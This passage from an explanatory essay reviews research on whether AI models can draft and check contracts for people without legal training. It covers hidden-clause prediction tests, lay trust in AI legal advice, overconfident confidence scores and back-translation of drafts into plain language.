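| Random guessing | 25% |
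| Lay readers, rest of the contract | 55% |
| Lawyers and judges, rest of the contract | 59% |
| Models, rest of the contract | 88% |
| Models, title only | 68% |
| Models, contract rewritten to favour the other side | 60% |

Law students did slightly better than lay readers, but the differences between the human groups were not statistically significant. The models scored from 70 percent (GLM 5.1) to 100 percent (Claude Opus 4.6).

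The models scored 63 points above random guessing when they had the contract, and 43 points above when they had only its title. General expectations about such contracts can therefore account for about two thirds of their success, which matches Arbel and Hoffman's estimate. For the law firm's fee agreement, the models did just as well with only the title, but for the rapper's contract, the unusual deal mentioned earlier, they did little better than guess.

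The rewritten contracts were harder because the usual answer was now often wrong. The models changed some of their predictions to fit the new text, so they weren't just repeating standard terms. But their accuracy was only 60 percent, and Arbel and Hoffman describe them as "excessively obstinate".

The models did worst on a follow-up question about price. The tea company had told its supplier that it expected to need 110,000 extra bottles, then refused to take them. Among the model runs that correctly answered that the company had to pay, none got the price right. The hidden term let the supplier charge either current prices or raw-material prices plus storage. In 81 of 84 runs, the model chose the fixed price in the contract's opening section. Human readers did much better on this question. Across all three contracts, though, the models answered both questions correctly 54 percent of the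 time, compared with about 26 percent for people.

Arbel and Hoffman also checked whether the models were just good at multiple choice. They collected 145 recent agreements and asked a yes-or-no question about who should win a dispute. Models often answered correctly from the description of the dispute alone. On the disputes that other models had mostly gotten wrong without the contract, supplying the contract raised accuracy from 26 to 49 percent. The text clearly helped, but accuracy was still no better than chance, and Arbel and Hoffman chose the hard disputes only after seeing the results.

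### 119 recent contracts

Three contracts are too few to support a general conclusion, so Arbel and Hoffman repeated the test on 119 commercial contracts that companies had filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, mostly in 2026. The same six models recovered the hidden clause 87 percent of the time overall, with individual scores between 84 and 92 percent. Memorised text can't explain the results for GPT 5.4 or Claude Opus 4.6, because both did about as well on the 112 contracts filed after their training ended as on the whole set.

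Accuracy depended on how standardised the document was. The models recovered 98 percent of the hidden clauses in promissory notes (written promises to repay a debt) and 95 percent in credit agreements. They recovered 76 percent in employment agreements and 61 percent in indemnification provisions, which parties negotiate more individually.

Fifteen of the 119 contracts accounted for about three quarters of the errors, and all six models missed the same five. In each of those five, the parties had reversed the conventional term. One licence, for example, allowed the buyer to pass its rights on to anyone without the owner's consent. The models were right 93.6 percent of the time when the hidden clause followed the usual practice or the law's default, and 59.8 percent when it didn't.

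That last comparison is the most useful one for people drafting their own documents, but the evidence for it is thin. A model labeled which clauses were unusual, and Arbel and Hoffman call the result only suggestive. The averages imply that about 22 of the 119 clauses were in that group. A model also wrote the test questions. Still, the rewritten contracts gave almost the same figure by a different method, which makes the pattern more believable.

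Arbel and Hoffman add that even at 60 percent, the models beat every group of people tested. That comparison seems unfair, because the human readers saw only the three original contracts, and nobody tested them on the rewritten ones or the 119. People might do worse on unusual terms too. The lawyers had some of the same difficulty as the models. On the bottle contract they did worse than lay readers, apparently because they expected the tea company to owe money only on signed purchase orders, which would have been normal but wasn't what these companies had agreed.

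### Whether a clause has a right answer to test against

Arbel and Hoffman designed their test partly as a reply to Grimmelmann and colleagues, who argue that nobody can establish a model's accuracy at legal interpretation because that would require an outside standard, and "there is no accessible source of ground truth for legal meaning". If there were such a source, they reason, courts could consult it instead of interpreting.

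Grimmelmann and colleagues give the example of an experiment by the lawyer Adam Unikowsky, who had Claude decide 37 Supreme Court cases. Claude reached the same result as the Court in 27 of them, but Unikowsky often found Claude's reasoning more persuasive than the Court's. Someone who shares that view can't treat the Court's decisions as the right answers, so for them the 73 percent match rate doesn't measure accuracy. Researchers can still compare models with judges, dictionaries or surveys, but Grimmelmann and colleagues think such comparisons measure only how far a model agrees with those sources.

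Hiding a clause lets a model's prediction be checked against the words the parties signed, a standard that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the model. This answers the objection well when the question is whether the rest of a contract reveals a missing term. But someone checking a draft can already see the clause and wants to know what it does, and a model that is excellent at predicting missing clauses could still misread it.

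Marking the answers also required some interpretation. The hidden term in the bottle contract let the supplier charge for stock it held because of a forecast, if the stock was obsolete, had been held for more than three months, or was left over when the contract ended. The tea company had sent a forecast, and the bottles had been in storage for several months. *Generative Gap Filling* counts "yes, because the company gave a projection" as correct and "yes, because the bottles have been held for an extended period" as wrong. Arbel and Hoffman concede that the rejected answer is tempting and that the clause's grammar is awkward. On a natural reading, the supplier needed both the forecast and the long storage, so even a lawyer who had read the clause could defend either answer.

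They acknowledge that the method fits only terms that the parties had agreed on but failed to write down, or would readily have agreed on if they had thought about them. If the parties disagreed, the contract contains no shared answer for a model to recover. The café owner and her designer may have been in that position.

The objection matters less to someone checking her own draft than to a judge. A judge has to decide what "all fees" means, whereas the café owner can replace the words before she signs. She only needs a model to warn her that a court might choose a reading she wouldn't like. Many clauses, such as a thirty-day notice period, also leave little room for argument, and for those the agreement of competent lawyers is a reasonable standard. Grimmelmann and colleagues are themselves more hopeful about models that help draft contracts under proper supervision than about models that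 interpret them for courts.

### People who want an unusual deal

A tenant who wants an ordinary lease has a good chance of getting one. If his prompt leaves something out, the model will probably fill the gap with the usual term, which is probably what he would have chosen. A software owner who is happy for her customer to pass the program on to anyone is less likely to get the contract she wants. Her deal resembles the licence that all six models got wrong, and unless she says so in her prompt, the draft will probably require her consent.

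If a user states a wish, it should usually get into the draft, since AI tools rarely changed an explicit term in the comparison with in-house lawyers described earlier. Whether a model checking the draft would read the clause correctly is less certain. When Arbel and Hoffman rewrote contracts to favour the other side, models often answered as if the usual deal still applied. The decisive clause was hidden in those tests, so the error rate may be much lower when a model is shown the clause. None of these studies measured how often current models misread an unusual clause they are shown.

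A second model offers less protection than a second independent reader would. In the test on 119 contracts, the six models' errors had an average correlation of 0.54, where 0 means no relation and 1 means they always fail together. All six models missed five of the contracts, and on two of those they gave the same wrong answer. If one model writes the usual term into a draft by mistake, another may well miss the error.

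AI drafting also removes some of the evidence that made the models so accurate. Arbel and Hoffman attribute their results to how people bargain. A party who accepts more risk usually asks for a better price, so each visible term is evidence about the hidden ones. They accept that this may not hold for contracts that AI agents write. In the café owner's contract, the model supplied most of the clauses from common practice, so a second model that reads only the draft will learn little about her. Her prompt contains better evidence of what she wants, so a checker should have it alongside the draft.

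Arbel and Hoffman propose that parties name a model in their contract and that its reading of any gap carry weight in court. Both sides could run the contract through the model before signing to check its interpretation. Grimmelmann and colleagues had already criticised an earlier version of this idea. They argued that so many details of the set-up can change a model's answer that the parties would have to negotiate those details too, and asked, "Why not negotiate the anticipated disputes directly?" Two small businesses would do better to negotiate the likely disputes. If a trial run shows that the owner would lose the designs by stopping early, she and the designer can rewrite the clause, which makes a court's choice of model much less important. Arbel and Hoffman also advise against applying their method to one-off deals unless the parties have clearly chosen it.

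The café owner would first have to realise that her request was unusual. "I own the designs" sounds ordinary, and so does stopping with two weeks' notice. She would need to have seen other design contracts to know that they often make ownership depend on full payment, and that she has to request a term letting her keep the work after paying two thirds of the price.

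## Why users without legal training cannot reliably check a draft

The usual reply to the dangers described so far is that the user can review the draft before signing it. Some courts now insist on this. Since June 2026, judges in New York have been able to adopt a rule that anyone who files AI-assisted papers must review them carefully and make sure they contain no invented cases or statutes. The filer's signature certifies that the review took place, and sanctions may follow if it didn't. A person representing herself owes the same review as a lawyer, as James Bryan Williams (2026), in *From Process to Evidence*, points out. (This Williams works at New York's Appellate Division and is not the Spencer Williams who wrote *Generative Contracts*.)

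Reviewing a draft protects the café owner only if she reads the text, understands its words, knows their legal effect, notices what is missing and recognises when she needs a lawyer. Some of these assumptions are much safer than others, and nobody seems to have tested them directly. James Williams found no research on whether self-represented people can judge the quality of AI-written legal text, so the evidence has to come from studies of contracts, legal advice and fact-checking.

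### Reading the draft and understanding its words

In *Objection Overruled!*, a study of trust in legal advice, Schneiders, Hyde and colleagues (2025) note that people rarely read the terms and conditions of websites. This is weak evidence about whether someone will read a contract she requested for her own business. Unlike a website user, she can change the terms, and the drafts that Spencer Williams got from GPT-4 were short. The assumption that she will read the document is probably the safest of the five, at least for the first draft. She also has to reread the whole document after each revision, because a model asked to change one clause may alter others, and people are more likely to skip this rereading.

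Contracts are also hard to follow. *Poor writing, not specialized concepts, drives processing difficulty in legal language* (Martínez, Mollica and Gibson, 2022) compared contracts with nine other kinds of English, across about ten million words. According to MIT News, these included newspaper articles, film scripts and academic papers. Rare jargon, passive verbs, unusual capitalisation and clauses placed in the middle of other clauses were all far more common in contracts.

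A centre-embedded clause interrupts another clause, as in this invented example: "The Designer shall, if the Client, having paid the second instalment, gives notice, stop work." The reader has to remember "shall" until reaching "stop work". The same duty is much easier to read when written as "If the Client gives notice after paying the second instalment, the Designer shall stop work."

In two experiments with 184 people, even experienced readers remembered and understood less of the passages that had these features. Centre-embedding impaired memory the most. Martínez and his co-authors conclude that contracts are hard to process because they are badly written, not because legal ideas are difficult. Adams Drafting's *A Comparative Corpus Analysis Tells Us Nothing We Don’t Already Know* objects that the comparison of texts told people who draft contracts nothing new. The experiments still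 suggest that a person who can't follow a clause should ask the model to rewrite it more simply.

### From the words to the legal effect

The café owner knew every word of the clause that made the designs hers "upon payment in full of all fees under this Agreement". Simpler wording would not have helped her, because she needed to know how a judge would apply the clause to a job that ended early.

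*The Journey to Comprehensibility*, a study of court forms, cites an argument by Assy that explains the difference. To understand a legal text, a person has to know the concepts and rules behind it, sort the facts into the right categories and apply the rules to them. Assy thinks this takes legal training and that putting the text in plain language can't replace that training. This doesn't contradict Martínez and colleagues, because the two concern different kinds of understanding. A reader can understand everything a passage says and still not know how a court would apply it.

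Suppose a woman in England owns a house with her husband and writes in her will, "I leave my half of the house to my daughter." The sentence is clear, but if the couple own the house as joint tenants, a common arrangement, her share passes to her husband automatically when she dies, whatever the will says. She couldn't discover this by rereading the will, because the rule isn't in it.

Lay people have some skill at reading contracts, since they guessed hidden terms almost as well as lawyers in the test described earlier. That skill is mostly commercial common sense, which helps them guess what two businesses would probably have agreed to but doesn't help with a rule about joint ownership.

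### Judging advice by how it sounds

A user who can't work out a clause's effect can ask a chatbot, but then she has to judge the answer. To test how people respond to legal advice from a model and from lawyers, Schneiders and colleagues prepared 18 questions about UK traffic, planning and property law, based on posts to an online forum. GPT-4o and a specialist lawyer each answered every question. People living in the UK then rated, from 1 to 9, how confident they would feel acting on an answer.

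| Experiment | People | Average rating, model's advice | Average rating, lawyers' advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source hidden | 50 | 7.23 | 6.74 |
| Source named | 50 | 7.42 | 7.30 |
| Source hidden, repeated with new people | 78 | 7.08 | 6.82 |

People who didn't know the source were more willing to act on the model's advice. When the researchers named the source, the gap shrank to a size that chance could explain. Another 110 people tried to tell the two kinds of answer apart and had a 59 percent chance of ranking a pair correctly, only a little better than guessing.

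The preference for the model is small. The high averages may matter more for someone checking a draft, because people felt fairly ready to act on whatever they read. The study didn't test whether the advice was right, but some of the model's answers conflicted with the lawyers'. One homeowner asked about a metal fence that the council had rejected. The model cited planning statutes and recommended complying with the council. The lawyer said that a fence within certain height limits needs no planning permission, and that limits on colour and material apply only in special cases, such as conservation areas. A reader would have to know planning law to choose between the two answers.

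The model's answers were shorter than the lawyers', averaging 124 words against 170, but they were harder to read. They scored 72 on Lix, a scale based on sentence length and long words, where anything above 60 is very difficult. The lawyers' answers scored 57. Schneiders and colleagues suggest that people may have mistaken complicated wording for quality. Lawyers also tend to hedge, which may have made them sound less sure of the law than the model did.

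These results cover one model, released in 2024, and three lawyers, one of whom co-wrote the study. The same team ran the repeat experiment, and no other group seems to have tried it with newer models. More recent surveys suggest trust is still fairly high. *Large Language Models in the UK* (2026) found that people trusted information from models on many subjects, including legal matters, and that regular users trusted it more.

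Some people are warier. One respondent in *Trade-Offs in Deploying Legal AI* (2026) wrote, "I would never rely on it in a legal dispute", while another thought AI could help by pointing out things people had overlooked. What people say about advice may also not match what they do. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), neither AI nor human advice changed how people behaved when they had incentives.

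### Asking a model to explain

She could have a second model check the first one's work. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) studied how this kind of help affects a person's judgment. In the study, 162 American adults read AI-written answers to questions about three science news articles, such as where a study took place or what it found. They marked each answer correct or incorrect, and about 30 percent of the answers were wrong. One group could open the full article, another saw the three most relevant paragraphs, and a third saw a model's explanation of the answer.

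| Help | Seconds per correct judgment | Judgments that were right | Answers accepted | Wrong answers caught (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 45.8 | 85.7% | 71.5% | 74% |
| Three paragraphs | 33.0 | 83.1% | 64.7% | 81% |
| Model's explanation | 25.4 | 80.8% | 86.5% | 40% |

The estimates in the last column follow from the two columns before it. If c is the share of correct answers that people accepted and i is the share of wrong answers they caught, then

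share judged rightly = 0.7c + 0.3i

share accepted = 0.7c + 0.3(1 − i)

Subtracting the second line from the first gives 0.3(2i − 1). For the group with explanations, this difference is 0.808 − 0.865 = −0.057, so i is about 0.4.

Explanations nearly halved the time people needed. Overall accuracy didn't differ significantly between the groups, because people who saw explanations accepted almost everything, and most of it was correct. But they caught only about half as many errors as the other groups and felt just as confident in their judgments.

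The harm mainly affected answers that summarised or combined several parts of an article. On simple facts, such as a study's location, all three groups did about equally well. Contracts raise both kinds of question. Anyone can check that the price is $12,000, but the café owner has to combine the clauses on payment, ownership and termination to work out who owns the designs if the contract ends early.

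The experiment probably made explanations look less useful than they can be. The researchers prompted the model to justify each answer, right or wrong, although participants believed it was checking the answers. Sometimes it disagreed with a wrong answer anyway. An explanation that gave the case for and against might mislead people less. The group that saw explanations also couldn't open the article, whereas a user always has her draft. Still, she can easily get a one-sided explanation by asking, "Why is this clause good for me?"

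### Asking a model how sure it is

A confidence score would be a useful warning if models gave low scores when they were wrong. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (John, Singh and Panachakel, 2026) tested whether they do, in early 2026, using 60 disputes under Indian contract law adapted from established cases. Three consumer services had to give a verdict on each dispute and rate their confidence from 1 to 10.

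| Service | Right | Wrong | Wrong with confidence of 9 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-5.2) | 53 | 7 | 4 |
| Perplexity | 46 | 14 | 9 |
| Meta AI | 41 | 19 | 19 |

A user who saw a lawyer whenever the score fell below 9 would have caught three of ChatGPT's seven errors, five of Perplexity's 14 and none of Meta AI's.

The services did worst on ten cases about recent law, mainly a 2018 amendment, scoring seven, six and five out of ten. In one case, a seller broke a contract and the buyer paid someone else to complete the deal, then sued the seller for the cost. The amended law requires the buyer to give at least 30 days' written notice first. Perplexity's answer instead gave a made-up notice period of seven days.

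The prompt may have inflated the scores, since it asked for a definite verdict and instructed each service to answer as a judge of India's Supreme Court. But a user who asks a yes-or-no question about her contract is also asking for a definite verdict. The numbers are small, and newer models may rate themselves more accurately.

### Noticing what is missing

James Williams divides the mistakes in AI-drafted legal documents into errors of commission, which appear in the text, and errors of omission, where something is missing from it. Software already helps with some errors of commission. In a test Williams describes, programs that check the citations in legal briefs reliably caught citations to cases that didn't exist, but were much less reliable when a brief misrepresented a real case. The program that found the most errors caught 83 percent of them, but it also flagged more correct citations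 than wrong ones.

Williams's claim that a reviewer can find an omission only by redoing the work seems too strong for contracts. If the café owner asked for a right to stop and the draft doesn't contain one, she can find this out by checking the draft against her list of requests. She could also compare the draft with a good standard form and see that hers lacks the form's clause on rejected sketches.

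Williams is right about anything that neither her list nor the form covers. The owner won't look for a term about stopping after two payments if she has never imagined stopping. A standard form may not help her either, since many would contain the same ownership clause.

### Knowing when to ask a lawyer

A user who can't find a problem in a draft may also not realise that she needs help. *Credible, Not Always Correct* (Owens, Çetinkaya and colleagues, 2026) summarises research from several countries on how people handle legal problems. People often fail to recognise that a problem is legal, and when they do, they usually don't seek professional advice.

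Someone who knows that her problem is legal still has to decide whether to pay a lawyer, which is hard. Suppose a lawyer would charge the café owner $345 to spend an hour reading her contract. If the review could save her from losing $8,000, it is worth paying for when the chance that it will do so is above about 4 percent (345 ÷ 8,000 = 0.043). The owner knows the fee and how much she is about to spend on designs, but she can't estimate the chance that the contract contains a problem that would lead to such a loss, because she would need to know how clauses like hers go wrong.

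John and colleagues also surveyed 380 Indian law students about how often they checked AI-generated citations. Those who had come across invented cases several times averaged 4.2 out of 5, while those who never had averaged 2.8. The survey can't show whether experience made students more careful, since those who check more will also find more fakes.

Users get fewer lessons of this kind from contracts, because an invented case is exposed when someone looks it up, but a bad ownership clause does no harm until the deal breaks down. A café owner who has never stopped a job early may decide that her last three AI-drafted contracts are safe because they caused no trouble.

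### What people say they do

Owens and colleagues, at universities in Durham and Edinburgh, looked for accounts of how people check AI legal help. They searched six Reddit forums, three about law and three about AI, for posts from January 2023 to January 2026, and kept those in which someone described using AI for their own legal matter. This left 153 accounts from 10,289 candidates, with 5,341 comments. In 77.1 percent of the accounts, the AI had drafted a letter or other document.

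Only 17.3 percent of the threads mentioned an independent check, such as asking another model, looking up the law or consulting a professional. Fifteen people had compared several models, and one described making them "argue with each other". In 19.6 percent of the threads, the poster asked the forum to assess the AI's work while they could still act on the replies. Even if no thread included both kinds of check, more than 60 percent mentioned neither.

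A person may check a document without mentioning it, so the actual share who checked could be much higher, as Owens and colleagues acknowledge. They also write that people usually acted on the advice because of its lawyer-like form and reassuring tone "alone", but a post that doesn't mention checking can't show this.

People who post on Reddit also differ from users in general. Someone whose AI letter worked is more likely to write about it than someone whose letter failed, and success stories far outnumbered failures. Some posts may have been advertising. The posts are better evidence of how people check, and why they feel safe without checking, than of how many people check.

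In the legal forums, 65.9 percent of comments discussed the substance of the problem, compared with 11.3 percent in the AI forums. Posts in the AI forums attracted more comments, an average of 38.4 compared with 2.5 in the legal forums, but most were jokes, encouragement or arguments about whether the post was genuine.

Several people valued AI letters because they sounded as if a lawyer had written them. One landlord waived a fee within minutes of receiving a letter that cited the relevant law. Such a letter can work by impressing its reader, even if its legal claims are weak, but a contract can impress both people who sign it and still leave the wrong one owning the designs. Success with AI letters is therefore a poor reason to trust AI contracts, though it probably encourages people to do so.

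### Lawyers, cost and the alternative

Lawyers make mistakes too, as the comparison with in-house lawyers showed, and they don't check drafts perfectly. In Withers v. City of Aberdeen, a 2026 Mississippi case that James Williams describes, a lawyer filed papers containing invented material even though the lawyer's firm had a written policy requiring its lawyers to verify AI output.

Checking also takes lawyers' time. Yuvaraj (2025) argues in *The Verification-Value Paradox* that the more efficient AI makes a lawyer, the more work she has to verify by hand, so the net benefit is often negligible. For example, if AI cuts a drafting job from five hours to one but checking the result takes four, the lawyer saves no time.

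Yuvaraj calls this a hypothesis in the University of Auckland's *Lawyers should keep their own counsel when it comes to using AI* (2025). Slaw's *GenAI, the Verification-Value Paradox* (2025) replies that the hypothesis rests on no solid new evidence, and that lawyers adopt AI for the parts of a file where it helps. That seems fair, since some output is much quicker to check than to write. But even if Yuvaraj is right, a lawyer can find more errors by spending more time, whereas the café owner could spend four more hours on her contract and still not know how a court would read "all fees".

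For many people representing themselves, a model is the only help available. When someone dies without a will, the law decides who inherits, so a will with an unchecked clause may still come closer to what she wanted. This is a good reason to use an AI draft when the alternative is no document, but it doesn't make her review of the draft more reliable.

Only the user knows what she wants, so she can judge better than any lawyer whether a draft matches it. A lawyer might approve the ownership clause in the café owner's contract as normal, but the owner would have objected as soon as someone told her what it did.

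### What a non-expert can check

A person without legal training can check the parts of a draft that she can compare with what she already knows or can easily look up. She knows the names, the price and the dates, and she can check that the draft includes each request in her prompt. She can also mark every clause she didn't ask for and every word she can't explain, and compare a revised draft with the previous version.

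A user without legal training can look up the addresses and cases in a court filing. One Reddit user nearly failed to serve a defendant after relying on a court address the AI had made up. A quick search would have caught the error. A search can also show that a cited case exists, but the user may not be able to tell whether the case supports their argument.

A user without legal training can't reliably judge whether a court will enforce a clause, what rights a "licence" leaves with the other party, or whether a rule outside the document overrides it, as with the jointly owned house. She also can't notice that a term is missing if it covers an event she has never thought of. Reading more carefully does little to solve these problems, and a model's explanation or high confidence score may only make her more confident.

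The café owner can spot some problems herself if she asks the right question. If she had considered what would happen after stopping at two payments, she could probably have seen the danger in "payment in full" without knowing any law, but nothing in the draft prompted her to consider it.

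## Translating the draft back into plain language

Back-translation could have prompted the café owner to think about stopping early. It turns the finished legal text back into plain language so that she can compare it with what she asked for. The method has four steps:

1. The user states what she wants in her own words.
2. A model drafts the document.
3. Another model, or the same one in a fresh session, receives only the draft and restates in plain language what it requires and permits.
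4. The user or a program compares the restatement with the request.

When the AI restates the draft in plain language, the user can compare the restatement with her original request without working through the legal wording herself. This check depends on the restatement being correct and mentioning the things she would care about.

### Where the method comes from

A psychologist who writes a questionnaire in English and hires someone to translate it into Palauan usually can't read the result. Brislin's *Back-Translation for Cross-Cultural Research* (1970) popularized a solution. One bilingual person translates the English text. Another, who has not seen the original, translates that version back into English. The researcher compares the two English versions and discusses any differences with the translators. Brislin tried this with 94 bilingual people at the University of Guam, who translated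 or back-translated six essays in ten languages.

Brislin also warned that the two English versions could match even if the translation was bad, as Coulthard (2013) recounts in *Rethinking Back-Translation for the Cross-Cultural Adaptation of Health-Related Questionnaires*. Both translators might habitually pair words that aren't really equivalent, such as "amigo" and "friend". A skilled back-translator might make sense of a poor translation. Or the translation might keep so much English grammar that it is easy to translate back but useless to people who don't speak English.

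Each of these failures can happen with a contract. The drafting and restating models might both mistake "transfer of the files" for transfer of the copyright. The restating model might infer what a muddled clause was probably for and describe that clearly, but a judge would still have to interpret the clause as written. The drafting model might also copy the user's phrase almost unchanged, as in "The Client owns the Designs." The restatement would then match her request perfectly, even though the clause doesn't specify when her ownership begins or which designs it covers.

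Sometimes the original text is the problem. Coulthard describes a 1963 survey in Laos whose questions were translated from English through Thai into Lao and back again. Some came back so different that the researcher rewrote the English. The café owner might likewise find she needs to change her request, because "I own the designs" doesn't cover what happens if she stops early.

Coulthard argues in the thesis that nobody ever demonstrated the value of back-translation and that expert translators don't need it. When two experts translated a questionnaire, a back-translation of an early draft revealed nothing they hadn't already discussed and missed many problems they had discussed. This was only one questionnaire, and the café owner has no expert to rely on, so even a weak check might help her. But the result is a good reason not to treat a clean back-translation as a substitute for a lawyer.

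### Why the restating model should not see the request

A model that has just read the user's statement "I own the designs" may interpret the ownership clause as saying the same. Its restatement would then match her request even if the clause didn't grant her ownership, and the comparison would miss the error. Leading questions similarly changed models' verdicts about insurance contracts.

To back-translate a draft, the owner should open a new session, switch off any memory of earlier chats, and paste in the draft alone. Asking "Can you explain this contract in plain English?" in the chat that produced the draft is not back-translation, because that chat already contains the request.

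If the request is hidden, the model has only the draft and can't identify which clauses will surprise the owner. The solution is to leave the request out of the restating step but use it in the comparison.

### Two restatements of the café contract

Under the café contract, the designs become the owner's "upon payment in full of all fees under this Agreement." A model that receives the draft and a request for a simple summary might write:

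> You own the designs once you have paid.

The summary sounds right because she asked to own the designs and expects to pay for them, so she would probably approve it. But the everyday phrase "once you have paid" is even less clear than the legal phrase it replaced. It could mean once she has paid what she owes so far, and it gives her no reason to think about what would happen if she stopped after two payments.

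A better restatement would be:

> You own none of the designs until you have paid the full $12,000. If you stop after the second payment, you will have paid $8,000 and will probably own nothing. A court might decide that you only had to pay the fees due by then, but you should not count on it.

The restating model can write this without access to her request. It needs instructions, suitable for almost any contract, to state when each right begins, what has to happen first, and what each side is left with if the contract ends early. To follow them, the model has to read the clauses on payment, ownership and termination together. It should also flag a phrase such as "all fees" if its meaning is seriously in doubt, instead of silently choosing one reading.

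The comparison might then look like this, supposing that the draft also lets the designer show the work in a portfolio.

| What she asked for | Restatement | Result |
|---|---|---|
| "I own the designs" | You own nothing until you have paid all $12,000, even if you stop early. | Possible conflict, so ask her |
| "Either of us can stop with two weeks' notice" | Either of you can end the contract by giving two weeks' notice. | Match |
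| Nothing | The designer can show your designs in a portfolio. | Addition, so ask her |

The second row matches only if she reads it apart from the other rows. A program that compared one line at a time could approve her right to stop and miss what she would give up by using it.

### A round trip through formal logic

A program can't prove that two passages of ordinary English mean the same thing. It can prove this for many logical formulas, and Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026), in *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, used that fact to automate the comparison. Their method translates a rule three times:

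T₁: original rule x → formula y

T₂: formula y → plain-language rule x′

T₃: plain-language rule x′ → formula y′

Each translation is a separate request to a model, with no memory of the others, so the model writes y′ without access to the original rule. A program called an SMT solver then looks for a situation in which one formula is true and the other false. If no such situation exists, the formulas are equivalent.

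Suppose a rule says, "Drivers must stop for a school bus unless a barrier separates them from it." If x′ leaves out the barrier, y′ will require every driver to stop. The solver can then produce a driver on the far side of a barrier, who may keep going under y but must stop under y′. Nobody has to write a correct formula in advance for this check, much as Laban and colleagues' reversible edits avoided the need for a correct answer.

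Amrollahi and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 translate 150 rules from the Texas Transportation Code, such as those on passing and signalling, and 77 from the Parks and Wildlife Code, such as those on licences and catch limits. For each code, the researchers gave the models a fixed vocabulary of logical terms. A person had sketched each vocabulary and a model had extended it.

On the first attempt, the two formulas agreed for 44.7 to 67.1 percent of the rules, depending on the code and the model. The upper figure is 66.2 percent in an earlier version of the paper by Amrollahi and colleagues, because that version counts a rule for which GPT-5.2 produced no usable formula.

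When the formulas disagreed, a model tried to identify the first incorrect translation. The system redid that translation and any later ones, up to three times. The researchers compared this with redoing a randomly chosen translation and with starting again from the original rule. The table gives the share of rules whose formulas agreed at the end.

| Rules and model | No repair | Random translation redone | All redone | Diagnosed translation redone |
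|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic, Claude | 44.7% | 66.7% | 64.7% | 85.3% |
| Traffic, GPT | 61.3% | 78.7% | 84.7% | 82.7% |
| Wildlife, Claude | 62.3% | 77.9% | 81.8% | 85.7% |
| Wildlife, GPT | 67.1% | 77.6% | 85.5% | 78.9% |

Diagnosis worked well for Claude, though in two repeat runs on the wildlife rules it did no better on average than starting again. GPT-5.2 nearly always placed the fault in T₁, largely because it had instructions to check the translations in order and stop at the first fault. When Claude diagnosed GPT's translations instead, agreement rose to 90.7 percent for the traffic rules and 94.7 percent for the wildlife rules.

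A drafting tool would have the same difficulty finding where an error occurred. If the restatement doesn't match the café owner's request, the mistake could be in either the draft or the restatement. A tool that always revised the draft would sometimes change a good clause because the restatement was wrong. A person who examined 11 of the failed Texas rules agreed with Claude in only seven cases about which translation had first lost the meaning.

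### What agreement can and can't establish

If all three translations preserve a rule's meaning, the formulas from T₁ and T₃ must agree. But they can also agree when a translation is wrong. Suppose T₁ drops the barrier exception from the school bus rule. T₂ then accurately describes the incomplete formula, and T₃ turns that description back into the same formula. The solver reports a match even though both formulas lack the exception.

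To see how often rules that matched had still changed in meaning, Amrollahi and colleagues had a separate, smaller model compare each original rule with its plain-language version. They counted a rule as having drifted if the model classified the two as contradictory or unrelated. After diagnosed repair, rules that failed the solver's test had drifted about 1.4 to 2.5 times as often as rules that passed.

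Drift was still common among the rules that passed. Across both codes and both models, 57 of 378 passing results (15 percent) had drifted, compared with 23 of 75 failing results (31 percent). Drift was more likely in results that failed, but most of the drifted results had passed.

The drift figures are rough, because the comparison model wasn't built for legal text and shared wording tends to mislead it. In a small check, one of the researchers read 25 of Claude's first formulas without knowing which had passed. Thirteen of the 14 passing formulas and eight of the 11 failing ones captured the rule fully. The other four each got a detail wrong. On this evidence, a failed test is a good reason to recheck a clause but only weak evidence that the clause is wrong.

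The inputs were also statutes, which are finished texts with a meaning to preserve. A useful contract has to add to the café owner's one-sentence request, so a strict test of equivalence would reject every good draft. The comparison needs two separate checks, one for whether the draft covers everything she requested and one for what it adds. A program can attempt both checks, but only she can decide whether the additions are acceptable.

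The Texas experiment also treated each rule on its own. The café owner's problem comes from three clauses that look harmless separately, so a clause-by-clause restatement of her contract could translate each one correctly without revealing the problem.

### How accurate plain-language versions are

Models write legal explanations that people find easy to read, but several studies have found serious errors in them. Le (2026), in *From Benchmarking to Reasoning*, had four models explain each of 60 difficult articles of Vietnamese law to a layperson twice, with a practical example. Law students scored the explanations for accuracy and recorded any errors, while 253 people without legal training scored them for readability.

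| Model | Accuracy (out of 5) | Readability (out of 5) | Errors in 120 explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 4.71 | 4.78 | 196 |
| Grok-1 | 4.39 | 4.93 | 89 |

Claude 3 Opus had the highest accuracy score of the four models but misinterpreted legal terms 41 times. An explanation can score well by getting the general rule right, even if it is wrong about a point that decides someone's case. Grok-1 never misinterpreted a term, and its errors were mostly in the examples. GPT-4o's most common fault was oversimplifying, which it did 48 times. All four models are old, and current ones very likely make fewer mistakes.

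Incorrect examples, which fit the rule but reach the wrong legal result, were among the most common errors overall. This matters for back-translation because the most useful line in the café owner's restatement, about stopping after the second payment, is an example. Models were better at rephrasing the law than at applying it, but rephrasing alone would probably not have helped her.

Even readers with legal training disagree about whether a plain version keeps the legal meaning. *JUDGEBERT* (Beauchemin, Albert-Rochette and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4 Turbo to simplify 297 French passages from Canadian insurance forms. Five law students rated from 1 to 10 how well each version preserved the legal details and exceptions. Their ratings matched only 26 percent of the time, and they scored 0.10 on a standard measure of agreement where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The students saw each passage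 without the rest of the contract, which made the task harder. But if law students can't agree on whether a simplification is accurate, a user's feeling that it sounds right is weak evidence that it's accurate.

Some of the difficulty comes from words that are interchangeable in conversation but not in law. Beauchemin and colleagues point out that in Quebec's legal usage an "automobile" moves by mechanical force, whereas a "vehicle" may also move by human force. A summary that replaced "automobile" with "vehicle" could lead a cyclist to think a car policy covers her bicycle.

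In *Towards Clear, Simple, and Inclusive Legal Language*, Zimina-Poirot, Gledhill and Bouyé (2025) find from worked examples that AI tools produce much simpler texts but don't account for legal implications. They did not measure error rates.

A wrong restatement can have legal consequences of its own. Beauchemin and colleagues cite a 2024 Canadian case in which a tribunal found Air Canada responsible for negligent misrepresentation after its chatbot misdescribed its bereavement fare rules. The café owner could not make such a claim against the designer if her own chatbot misdescribed her contract.

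### Lost exceptions and shared mistakes

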